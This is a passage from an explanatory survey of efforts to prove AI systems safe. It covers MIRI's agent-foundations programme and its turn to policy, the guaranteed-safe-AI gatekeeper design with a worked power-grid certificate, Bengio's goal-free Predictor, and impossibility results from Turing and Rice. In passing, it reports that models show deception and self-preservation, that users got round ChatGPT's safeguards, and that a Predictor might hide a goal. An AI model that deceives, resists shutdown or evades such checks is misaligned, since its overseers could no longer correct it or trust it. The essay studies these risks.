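Nate Soares, then the institute's executive director, replied that he did not expect a safe AGI to have bug-free or "literally proven-safe" code. He worried about early choices that seem minor but are very hard to undo. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to end text strings in the programming language C with a special character instead of recording their length, which still causes security flaws decades later. His position makes the programme easier to defend but moves it away from Plan A in the strict sense, because research that prevents bad early choices can be valuable without ever leading to a proof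 of safety.

### What the theory was supposed to provide

Supporters of the programme had been defending several different aims, four of which Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguished in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*. The most modest is that the research will help a little, for example by showing how flawed decision procedures could make an AI fail. A more ambitious aim, which the institute called deconfusion, is to understand basic concepts such as agency and choice well enough to think clearly about safety at all. Yudkowsky compared working without this understanding to planning a Moon landing before the invention of calculus.

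Unlike deconfusion, the remaining two aims require a finished theory. "Precise specification" means a theory exact enough for people to build at least one safe AI from the ground up. "Prediction" is much more demanding, because the theory has to work for every AI system, including those built by methods nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no researcher at the institute who had argued for prediction, although the independent researcher John Wentworth was working towards it.

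Dewey's objections apply mainly to the hope for an exact theory. If good reasoning is inherently messy, as Christiano suspected, no such theory exists. Even if one does, it may be impossible to use in practice. Deconfusion is harder to argue against. Abram Demski, who worked on the programme, did not believe there was a true theory of rationality, but he thought safety work was fairly hopeless while people remained so confused about what they were trying to make safe.

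The researcher Rohin Shah replied that an inexact theory cannot support long chains of reasoning, because each step adds an assumption that may be false. That seems a fair objection if deconfusion is expected to yield a guarantee, but it has less force if the aim is to avoid gross errors. Timing is also a practical problem, more for funders than for philosophers. Basic science has an excellent record over centuries, and Dewey cited Maxwell, Einstein and Turing in its favour, but nobody can predict when it will produce the insight needed for a particular machine.

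The research might even do harm. Rice and Manheim report that Wei Dai, an early contributor to the institute's decision theory, stopped doing such research partly because a better understanding of agents could help people build powerful AI sooner.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose work MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund have supported, makes a case for theory that applies directly to current AI. She told Will Petillo in an interview that nobody can reliably extrapolate from experiments without an underlying theory. A trend may continue until a system crosses some threshold and behaves differently. Developers may also switch to another algorithm, so that the old measurements no longer apply. If the change is dangerous enough, there will be no time to correct the forecast. Theorists can look further ahead because they can study algorithms mathematically before anyone builds them.

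Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts from AIXI and the mathematics of machine learning and tries to remove their unrealistic assumptions. One is that the agent can consider a complete and correct description of its world. A real agent is smaller than its world and can describe only parts of it. Her infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents that use partial descriptions and choose the action with the best guaranteed result, whatever the descriptions leave open. She reports that it leads to the best behaviour in puzzles like Newcomb's, where the agent cannot simulate a predictor that is simulating the agent.

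Kosoy hopes eventually to define exactly what it means for an agent to be aligned, that is, to pursue what people actually value. Researchers could then look for algorithms that provably fit the definition, or that fit it if certain well-supported conjectures are true, the standard cryptographers accept. She sees three ways this work could influence real systems. Someone might connect it to a future theory of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) or use it to design entirely new algorithms. If neither works, engineers might build practical systems by analogy with simple ones that theorists understand, as they have done before in machine learning.

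Her point about extrapolation is a strong reason not to rely on testing alone. The routes to application are much less certain. The first needs a theory of deep learning, and Kosoy acknowledges that nobody has a good explanation of why deep learning works. Analogy would give engineers useful guidance but no proof about the system they run. All of this work also takes time. Kosoy thought AI capable of threatening humanity was probably still several decades away, but when the institute's own researchers were polled in autumn 2023, their median estimate for AGI was nine years.

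### MIRI changes course

Lack of time was also the institute's main reason for giving up on its research. In 2017 it had already moved its main effort to a new, mostly secret project that sought foundations for an AI that people could align without relying on the usual training methods of machine learning. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports Soares's judgement that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself, but he thought progress was too slow given how soon AGI might arrive. The institute did not lack money, since Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million in 2020.

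Soares was not judging agent foundations, which had continued on a smaller scale. In the same update, MIRI named Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way to describe the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, as some of its most interesting public work of 2020. An employee who answered questions about MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, speaking only for himself, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", but said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. Ideas from agent foundations have shaped how people discuss AI risk, but nobody has used them to make a powerful AI provably safe.

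The institute's leaders spent the next two years looking for a better research plan and did not find one. In 2023 they turned to politics. MIRI's strategy update of January 2024 ranks policy and communication above research and sets the goal of an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, while politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than the leaders had expected. They still thought a halt was very unlikely, but every other plan they knew of seemed even less likely to work. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting the technical problem.

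So the institute adopted the political part of Plan B without changing its view of the technical part. When Soares gave up on the 2017 project, he and his colleagues remained just as pessimistic about other groups' alignment proposals. The slow progress of their theory shows that Plan A is hard, but it isn't evidence about whether the pragmatic safeguards they rejected in 2013 will work.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to yield significant results in time. The leadership had considered keeping the team under MIRI's legal umbrella with separate funding, but decided to separate. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the institute had "eliminated" the team, and that he had spent much of the year on the decision and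 on looking for money to continue.

One reader of the newsletter asked why MIRI would campaign for a halt, which only gains time, yet stop supporting research that could use that time. A staff member answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and might sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it. Kosoy raises the same question and answers that theory remains the most important work whether or not a halt succeeds. Another reader at first thought the decision a bad mistake, but after talking to the team concluded that the team would be better off setting its own agenda than staying in an organisation that expected little from it.

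MIRI's end-of-year update for 2024 extends the verdict to the whole field, which it says has moved "far too slowly to prevent disaster". By December 2025, according to MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, about seven people, including Yudkowsky and Soares, worked on communication. A governance team had drafted an international agreement, and the institute supported only a small amount of technical alignment research. Its 2026 budget of about $8 million included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, a category that included most of its governance work.

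Donors have since supported the new strategy generously. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, on top of the fundraiser's $3.4 million. Together these sums roughly tripled the institute's reserves. The announcement mentions new hires and ambitious plans, but not a return to the theory of agents.

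Formal work on agents has therefore passed mostly to individuals. Kosoy has continued her learning-theoretic agenda, and Garrabrant, Demski and their colleagues left to continue as independent researchers. Others apply singular learning theory, which is mathematics that helps explain how neural networks learn. Kosoy thinks they work more closely with experimenters than she or the institute's theorists have. These efforts are small, and one reader of the January 2024 strategy guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions. If that is roughly right, the slow progress so far is weak evidence that the problem cannot be solved, but better evidence that such a small group will not solve it by a particular date, which was the institute's reason for stopping.

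## Proving that an AI system acts safely in a modelled world

A newer form of Plan A does not need a theory of how an ideal agent should reason. Its supporters would take an AI built by ordinary methods, treat it as a black box if necessary, and prove a limit on the harm it can do in a particular job. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of designs. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Tegmark and Omohundro, whose scheme of machine-checked proofs belongs to the family.

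Each design has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings that gives, for every state and action, the possible next states and their probabilities. The specification turns the AI's behaviour in that model into a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that somebody is injured. The verifier calculates this number, or an upper limit on it. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permitted range. Under the proposal, the public would ideally decide this range through deliberation.

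Proving that an AI system acts safely in the physical world requires a world model, because whether the command "open valve 7" is safe depends on what is behind the valve. Proving that a sorting program works doesn't require one, because "sorted" describes only the program's output. The world model has to cover every effect of the AI that matters to the specification, and where it simplifies, it should err towards the worse outcome.

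Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can support such a limit. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but bridge engineers relied on approximate theory and generous safety margins rather than proofs.

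### Weaker and stronger versions

The odds of uncertain events are sometimes known. A grid operator with long records, for example, knows roughly how often a transformer fails. In other cases nobody has reliable odds, especially for what people will do. The world model can then include a range of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them. This avoids having to predict people exactly, but safety may be impossible to prove if the range is too wide, just as no car is provably safe from a collision if other drivers might do anything at all.

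Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one scale is not equivalent to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Judgements by a pool of people | Ad hoc tests |
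| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models written by people | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logical rules with learned components for some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
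| 5 | None needed, because the property holds in every possible world | Rules assembled by AI from parts that people have audited | The same attacks, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | An estimate that would become exact with unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, looking first where failures are most likely |
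| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A specification at level 7 would be close to what the Singularity Institute wanted for Friendly AI. Most of the uses that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss need much less. For example, a machine that makes DNA needs a rule for rejecting dangerous sequences, but it doesn't need a theory of human values.

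The paper requires a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. At level 6, more computation brings the estimate closer to the truth, but nobody knows how close it is at any moment. Level 9 is usually good enough for a formal proof, because the program that checks the proof may need only a few hundred lines of code.

One system can combine several levels. Its designers might prove very strong properties of a sensor while using a much rougher model of the people around the system. The overall guarantee then depends on the weakest assumption in the proof.

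### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple applied these ideas in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a research plan he wrote as a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The plan describes a "gatekeeper", a process that lets an AI act only after a proof has shown that it will stay within agreed limits. ARIA announced the funding in *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*.

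Experts first write the world model and the specification, with help from AI assistants of roughly human ability. They use a mathematical language designed for the purpose, and people review every change, much as programmers review changes to shared code. A training process then turns another AI, possibly far more capable than people, into a controller for the task. The training favours controllers that do the task well and are easy to verify.

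Another AI searches for a certificate, which is mathematical evidence that the controller meets the specification in the model. A small program that people have proved correct then checks the certificate. As in Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, people need to trust only this checker. If it rejects the certificate, it may return an example of how the controller could fail, which the training process can use in the next attempt.

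The surroundings may still stop behaving like the model after the controller has started work. Monitoring software therefore compares incoming measurements with what the model allows. In one version of the design, a fast verifier must also confirm before each action that a simple backup controller could very probably return the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over.

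The backup can do so because the verifier's previous check covered the state the system is now in. This is a proof by induction, like the one for the sorting program. The system starts in a state from which the backup can recover, and every permitted action leads to another such state. The backup only has to keep the system safe, not do the job well, so its behaviour is easier to prove. But the proof still depends on assumptions about the surroundings, and a change that makes the main controller unsafe might make the backup fail too. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the backup to depend on weaker assumptions. They also suggest letting a controller's permission expire after a fixed time, which reduces how far into the future the proof has to cover.

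### A year of running an electricity grid

One use ARIA (2024) proposed for the gatekeeper is balancing an electricity grid. Supply must closely match demand at every moment, or equipment starts to disconnect itself and the failure can spread. Suppose the specification limits the probability of a blackout to 1 in 1,000 per year. The figures below are invented, and the model is far simpler than any real one.

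In this model the grid is always in one of three states: normal, strained or blacked out. When the AI's controller runs the grid, a normal grid has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming strained in the next hour, and it never goes straight to a blackout. A strained grid has at most a 1 in 25,000 chance of a blackout in the next hour and at least an even chance of returning to normal.

The certificate gives each state a danger score. A normal grid scores 0, a strained one 0.0001 and a blackout 1. The checker has to confirm that the expected score never rises by more than one ten-millionth in an hour. From the normal state, the expected score after an hour is at most

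0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001,

which is exactly the permitted rise. From the strained state it is at most

0.00004 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00009,

which is lower than the 0.0001 it started from. The checker therefore accepts the scores.

These scores give an upper bound on the risk of a blackout over the whole year. If the grid starts in the normal state, its expected score at the first blackout or the end of the year, whichever comes sooner, is at most 8,760 hours × 0.0000001 per hour, or 0.000876. Because a blackout scores 1 and no state scores less than 0, the probability of a blackout cannot exceed the expected score. That probability is therefore at most 0.000876, which is just within the limit. In general, if the starting score is *s*, the largest expected rise per step is *c* and there are *N* steps, the probability of disaster is at most *s* + *cN*.

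Another controller might save money by keeping fewer power stations in reserve, so that the chance of a blackout in a strained hour may be as high as 1 in 10,000. The expected score from the strained state could then rise to 0.00015, and the checker would reject the certificate. No other set of scores would pass either, because the yearly risk in the model could now reach about 1.7 in 1,000.

A real grid has thousands of quantities that vary continuously, so the danger score has to be a formula instead of three numbers. An AI may need a lot of computation to find a formula that works. The checker then has to confirm that it works in every state, for example by dividing the states into regions and proving an inequality for each. The checker would also need a detailed model of the power lines, the weather and the controller's responses to derive probabilities like those in the example.

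The proof shows that the risk stays below 1 in 1,000 *in the model* if the grid starts in the normal state. Dalrymple and colleagues give a way to allow for a faulty model. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most *e*, a property proved with certainty in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> over *n* steps. This is the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's billion modifications. With *e* at one in a million per hour, the chance that the model fails during the year could reach 0.87 per cent, about nine times the proved limit on blackouts. Improving the model could therefore reduce the total risk much more than improving the proof.

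The specification leaves things out as well. It covers only blackouts, so a controller could satisfy it by cutting off the same poor district every evening. It also does not protect against an attacker who changes the controller's software, unless the model includes such attacks. People can add rules once they notice such omissions, but critics doubt that anyone could write adequate models and specifications for much more open-ended work.

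Under Dalrymple's sample specification, the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. On a power grid, "doing nothing" needs a careful definition, because if nobody balanced supply and demand, the power would soon fail anyway and hardly any blackout would count against the AI. A sensible comparison would be with the operators it replaces.

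### What a successful demonstration would show

Dalrymple hoped that success in one narrow field would change what governments and companies believe is possible. They might agree to run highly capable AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if this could reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level within 15 years. The guaranteed systems would also have to deliver more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. In his simplified model of competition between governments and companies, it would then be rational for each party to cooperate as long as the others did.

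A safe grid would be only modest evidence for this larger plan. Dalrymple sensibly looked for early applications that are scientifically well understood and reasonably predictable, but the most dangerous uses of AI may be neither. He also recognised that a reliable method for making AI obey any specification would help people who write harmful ones, so he wanted the machine-learning part of the work done in secure facilities.

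In a later edition of the plan, Dalrymple relaxed the mathematical standard by accepting verifiers at level 7 if they included adversarial training, in which the system practises against deliberate attempts to make it fail. ARIA has since changed its approach further, as its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* explains.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio wants to build Scientist AI, an AI that has no goals of its own. He launched a non-profit for this work in June 2025, citing evidence that leading AI models were developing behaviour such as deception and self-preservation (LawZero, 2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) blames this behaviour on two features of current training. Models learn to imitate text by people, who have goals, and developers then reward them for answers that evaluators like.

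The proposed Predictor gives the probability that a statement is true. Before training, a separate process rewrites the data so that claims do not look like facts. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025. Only direct measurements, results of computations and proved statements count as facts. The Predictor must also estimate whether a claim is true as part of explaining why someone made it. Users can then ask what is true as well as what a person would say.

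Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from a given starting point after seeing all the data. It rewards the Predictor only for coming closer to this target on a fixed set of data, never for what happens after someone uses its answers.

That restriction matters most when a prediction can make itself true. A published forecast that a bank will fail may cause depositors to withdraw their money, while a forecast that it will survive may reassure them, so either could turn out correct. An AI rewarded when its forecasts come true might learn to steer the world towards outcomes it can predict. Bengio and colleagues exclude that reward and leave the choice between such forecasts to separate code, whose rules people can inspect.

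Separate code also supplies any ability to act. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), such a program proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the consequences, and the program may install it only if the estimated harm is below a fixed threshold. The Predictor therefore serves as a learned world model inside a gatekeeper. Dalrymple and colleagues put an earlier version of Bengio's approach at level 2 on their scale for world models, or at level 4 if it passed additional checks.

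The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor despite all this. By "dangerous" Bengio and colleagues mean that the Predictor would probably enough lead to a particular serious harm even though the threshold is in place. They consider only harms that require large errors or many coordinated ones, such as underestimating the same danger across many questions. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how far each is from the training target, and prove that

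probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the Predictor's settings are still random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The inequality holds within each band, so it also holds for any mixture of bands that training may produce.

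Showing that *R* and *C* are small is harder than establishing the inequality. Bengio and colleagues argue for this less formally, and they give no measurements of either for a working system. They argue that *R* is small because a random program will almost never pursue a complicated harmful plan. But a random program will almost never be a good scientist either, and training is supposed to find a program that is, so the safety case depends heavily on *C*. Training pushes towards accuracy and does not directly favour dangerous Predictors over others that are equally accurate, so Bengio and colleagues expect any increase in the dangerous share to be accidental and limited.

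A critic could object that good predictions on hard questions may require the Predictor to plan internally, and that this ability might come to serve a hidden aim. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would either show up in the explanations the system must give for its predictions or have to make coordinated errors, which training penalises. That is plausible, but only experiments can show how well it works with large neural networks. They also set out the requirements for a method of rewriting the data, but have not supplied a finished one.

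Even if every assumption holds, the theorem covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. If the data contain no sign that a new chemical is poisonous, an honest Predictor may predict that it is safe, and people may die without contradicting the theorem. Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest errors, misuse, questions designed to trick the system, and the safety of agents built on it. They leave open whether the guarantee holds when several Predictors interact. The result is more general than a proof about one grid controller because it does not depend on the system's task, but its central assumption is harder to check. Engineers can compare a grid model with years of records, but they have no comparable record of how often training produces hidden goals.

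### Borrowing from cryptography

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is looking for a different kind of guarantee. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety group to start it. They want to do for AI safety what cryptographers did for secret codes. People used to design a code, wait for someone to break it and then patch it. Researchers later defined precisely what security means and looked for methods that satisfy the definition.

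Under one definition of secure encryption, an attacker chooses two messages and sees the encrypted form of one of them. The code is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance at telling which message was encrypted. Cryptographers then prove that anyone who could break the code could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible to solve. The guarantee depends on that belief and does not cover an attacker who steals the key, but it covers every attack that fits the definition, including attacks nobody has thought of.

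Cryptography also has methods that let a weak party check the claims of a much stronger one. For example, a colour-blind person can test a friend's claim that two balls, which look identical to the colour-blind person, have different colours. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind their back, secretly swaps them or leaves them as they are, and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the balls look the same to the friend too, the friend can only guess and has about a one in a million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore make the colour-blind person confident that the claim is true, even though they can't see the difference. A similar test for an AI would be valuable if people could no longer follow its work, but most questions about safety don't have such a simple way to detect lying.

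RESI aims to define safety goals in this way, find mechanisms that achieve them under stated assumptions, and prove which goals are impossible. It also plans to study when guarantees still hold after several systems are combined, since they might often fail. For example, a program that can read private files but send nothing and another that can send messages but read no files may each be harmless alone, but together they could leak the files if they can communicate.

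The institute has published its aims but no results, and it has not yet settled the topics and leaders of its working groups. Its answer to whether the approach is fast enough begins "It has to be". The founders add that partial results could help with current systems and that AI tools will speed up the research. Their record in cryptography is a reason to take the attempt seriously, but cryptographers can usually state what an attacker must not learn or forge. Nobody can state as clearly what a superintelligence must not do, and RESI may find that some of the most desirable definitions are impossible to satisfy.

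## Where a proof of safety can fail

A proof about an AI system establishes that a program meets a specification in a modelled world, but people want to know whether the machine they are about to switch on will hurt anyone. Someone must first find a proof. For it to show that the machine is safe, the specification must capture what people mean by harm, the model must resemble the real surroundings, the installed code and chips must behave like the program in the proof, and the proof itself must be correct.

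### No procedure can judge every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved, in effect, that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to itself, then runs forever if the procedure predicts that it will stop, and stops if the procedure predicts that it will run forever. The procedure's prediction about this program would be wrong in either case.

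Judging whether a program is safe is at least as hard as judging whether it stops. For any program, we can write a second one that simulates the first and, if the simulation stops, opens a safe that it must never open. The second program breaks the rule if and only if the first one stops. A procedure that could judge the safety of every program could therefore also determine which programs stop, which is impossible.

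Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers a much wider range of properties. Write φ<sub>*x*</sub> for the function that program *x* computes, meaning the output it gives for each input on which it stops. Let *P* be any set of such functions, for example those that never output a forbidden number. If at least one computable function belongs to *P* and at least one does not, no procedure can decide for every *x* whether φ<sub>*x*</sub> belongs to *P*. The theorem applies only to what a program computes, so a procedure can still check how the program is written, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. Opening a safe in the middle of a run is not strictly part of the function a program computes, but the argument about the safe shows that the same limit applies.

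This rules out only a procedure that works for *every* program. Suppose a program controls the inlet valve of a water tank that overflows above 100 litres. Each minute it reads the level and opens the valve only if the level is below 90, and an open valve adds at most 5 litres a minute. If the level starts at 95 or less, it will never exceed 95, because it cannot rise past 95 from below 90 and cannot rise at all from 90 or more. The rest of the program can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as it cannot affect the valve.

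"The level is at most 95 litres" is an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that people usually prove software safe by finding an invariant that excludes the harm. It concludes that designers should build systems containing AI agents so that a proof exists before deployment, instead of building first and looking for a proof afterwards. Omohundro gives the same answer to people who cite Turing's result against him. He wants to verify only software that its designers wrote with verification in mind, not arbitrary software.

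Some safe programs cannot be proved safe from a given set of axioms. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in the axioms and unlock the safe only if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, the program will never unlock the safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, nobody can prove this from the same axioms. A designer has no reason to build a controller like that.

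### What the papers of 2026 add

Kang and Kim's paper is one of four from 2026 that apply these classical results to AI. One is labeled a preprint and the other three list no journal or conference, so all four are best treated as unreviewed.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI submits and may approve or reject it only on evidence that a machine can check. If the rule is "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can eventually catch every violation by running the program, but it cannot approve every program that complies. If the rule is "answer every customer eventually", it can neither approve every program that complies nor reject every program that does not, because an answer today does not show that the next customer will get one, and a customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer.

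One of his test programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that no such number exists. The program passed every test up to a million steps, but a gatekeeper that certified it as safe would have settled the conjecture.

If programs have a time limit, the gatekeeper can always reach a verdict by running the program until the time is up, but it cannot always reach one faster. A program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict, so a gatekeeper that is never wrong must take about as long on this program as the program is allowed to run. The finite memory of real computers does not help much either, because they can reach too many states for anyone to check them all.

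Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs to measure how often ordinary ones are hard to check. Of these, 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30 per cent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest he generated, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. Hard cases are therefore rare unless somebody writes a program to defeat the checker. But people most want a proof when they fear that an AI would write such a program.

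A gatekeeper can still guarantee safety if it rejects everything it cannot verify as safe, though it will then reject some safe programs too. The Linux operating system checks small programs this way before running them in its core. "Proof-carrying code" follows the same rule and requires each program to come with a proof that it is safe. Dalrymple's gatekeeper already works this way, so the impossibility theorems are no objection to it.

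Kang and Kim add that a cleverer AI cannot remove the limit. It can find more proofs and find them sooner, but when its search fails, nobody can tell in general whether the program is unsafe, is safe but has no proof, or has a proof that the AI has not found yet.

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether a safe system will still be safe after it rewrites itself. He models rewriting as a rule Φ that turns each program *x* into a successor Φ(*x*). By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every *x* whether the rewrite changes it from safe to unsafe or the reverse. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can remain certified as safe, so no AI can be both fully general and certifiably safe.

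That conclusion is much stronger than the theorem. The proof assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A sound outside checker of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro propose would prevent this, so the theorem does not apply to a system whose changes are all checked this way. Such a system can keep changing indefinitely, though it will miss some improvements whose safety it cannot prove. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts requirements of this kind as sacrifices of generality, but the mathematics does not show that the sacrifice has to be large.

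He also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because the supervisor would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own. This worry is reasonable for AIs that judge each other's behaviour, but it does not apply to a proof checker, which can be a short, simple program.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so strings without any pattern have high complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a given set of axioms cannot prove that any specific string has a complexity above a certain limit. Hasan considers strings that record an AI's input, its output and the policy it should follow, and proves that there is a limit *n* for which no proof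 can establish both that a record complies with the policy and that its complexity is above *n*.

Hasan infers from this that no verifier can certify all the compliant records above a given complexity. The inference fails because the difficulty is in proving that a record is complex, which the verifier doesn't need to do. Suppose the policy forbids a vehicle to exceed 30 kilometres an hour. A log of a million erratic speeds may be extremely complex, but the verifier only has to compare each speed with 30. Hasan's practical advice to attach a proof to each output is sensible even without the theorem.

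### The specification may not describe the harm

A controller that never opened the valve would also satisfy the specification for the tank. Somebody would soon notice this gap, but gaps are harder to notice in a specification meant to cover harm in general.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing programs, argued that there are substantial gaps between the properties people care about and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules has theoretical as well as practical limits. This is plausible for an aim like "do no harm", but much less so for a limit on the liquid level in a tank.

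In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) uses the example of misinformation, observing that a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context. Whether a chatbot's answer does harm may then depend on whether its reader posts it online or uses it in a political speech, which a rule about the answer's text cannot capture.

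A reader who replied to Dickson distinguished a program's own behaviour from its effects on everything else. People can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions at once, because this concerns only what the program does. It would be far harder to prove that the program will never damage another system on the internet. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server, and the specification would have to describe that server and every other one.

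The same distinction was also central to the argument over DNA synthesis machines. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested proving, for a given machine and sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative bound. Dickson replied that nobody can predict what a new virus will do to a human body. Hatfield-Dodds thought Tegmark and Omohundro were asking for a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, which he compared to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

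Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had meant a biosafety board, not the machine, to judge which sequences are harmful. The board would approve a list of sequences, and the hardware would make only those with the board's digital signature. People can state that rule exactly, and it would be a great improvement on machines that anyone can buy for a few thousand dollars and use without control. But if the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it, and the proof will still be valid.

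So Omohundro is right about the narrow claim, although the critics were right about the broad one. But the narrow claim has to be useful enough to justify the work, and for many dangers nobody has proposed a rule as simple as a list of approved sequences.

### The model may omit what matters

Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the landing software fail. The guarantee did not cover the descent through the atmosphere, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that, by one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from about 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

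He argues that formal guarantees about the physical world will at best concern rough approximations over short periods. He points out that companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars and use formal methods to develop them, yet no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. He thinks the models needed for proofs against the most serious AI threats are far out of reach. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data about the starting state of the system it represents. A map of about a millionth of a human brain, made by scientists at Google, took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

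These figures would be decisive if a proof had to simulate the world in detail, but it does not. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass *m*, the spring has stiffness *k*, and *x* and *v* are the weight's distance from rest and its speed, then the total energy

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

stays constant. The first term cannot be negative, so *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). This one line covers all future time without simulating any of it.

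The method needs some quantity that limits what can happen, like the energy of the spring or the level of the tank. Another participant doubted that anything so simple exists for a mind built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail. He would prove only that they stay within certain constraints, so the proof would have to cover whatever enforces the constraints rather than the AI itself.

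He also pointed to the world's bridges, about five million of them, which rarely collapse even though engineers design them with approximate models. If a proof assistant contained the engineers' design rules, anyone could check that a bridge designed by an AI followed them. A critic replied that the rules work because the people who apply them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out.

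Omohundro accepted that present engineering practice would not withstand such an opponent. He proposed defining a class of adversaries and proving that none of their possible attacks succeeds. This is better than relying on good intentions, but the definition of the class is part of the model and may leave out an attack.

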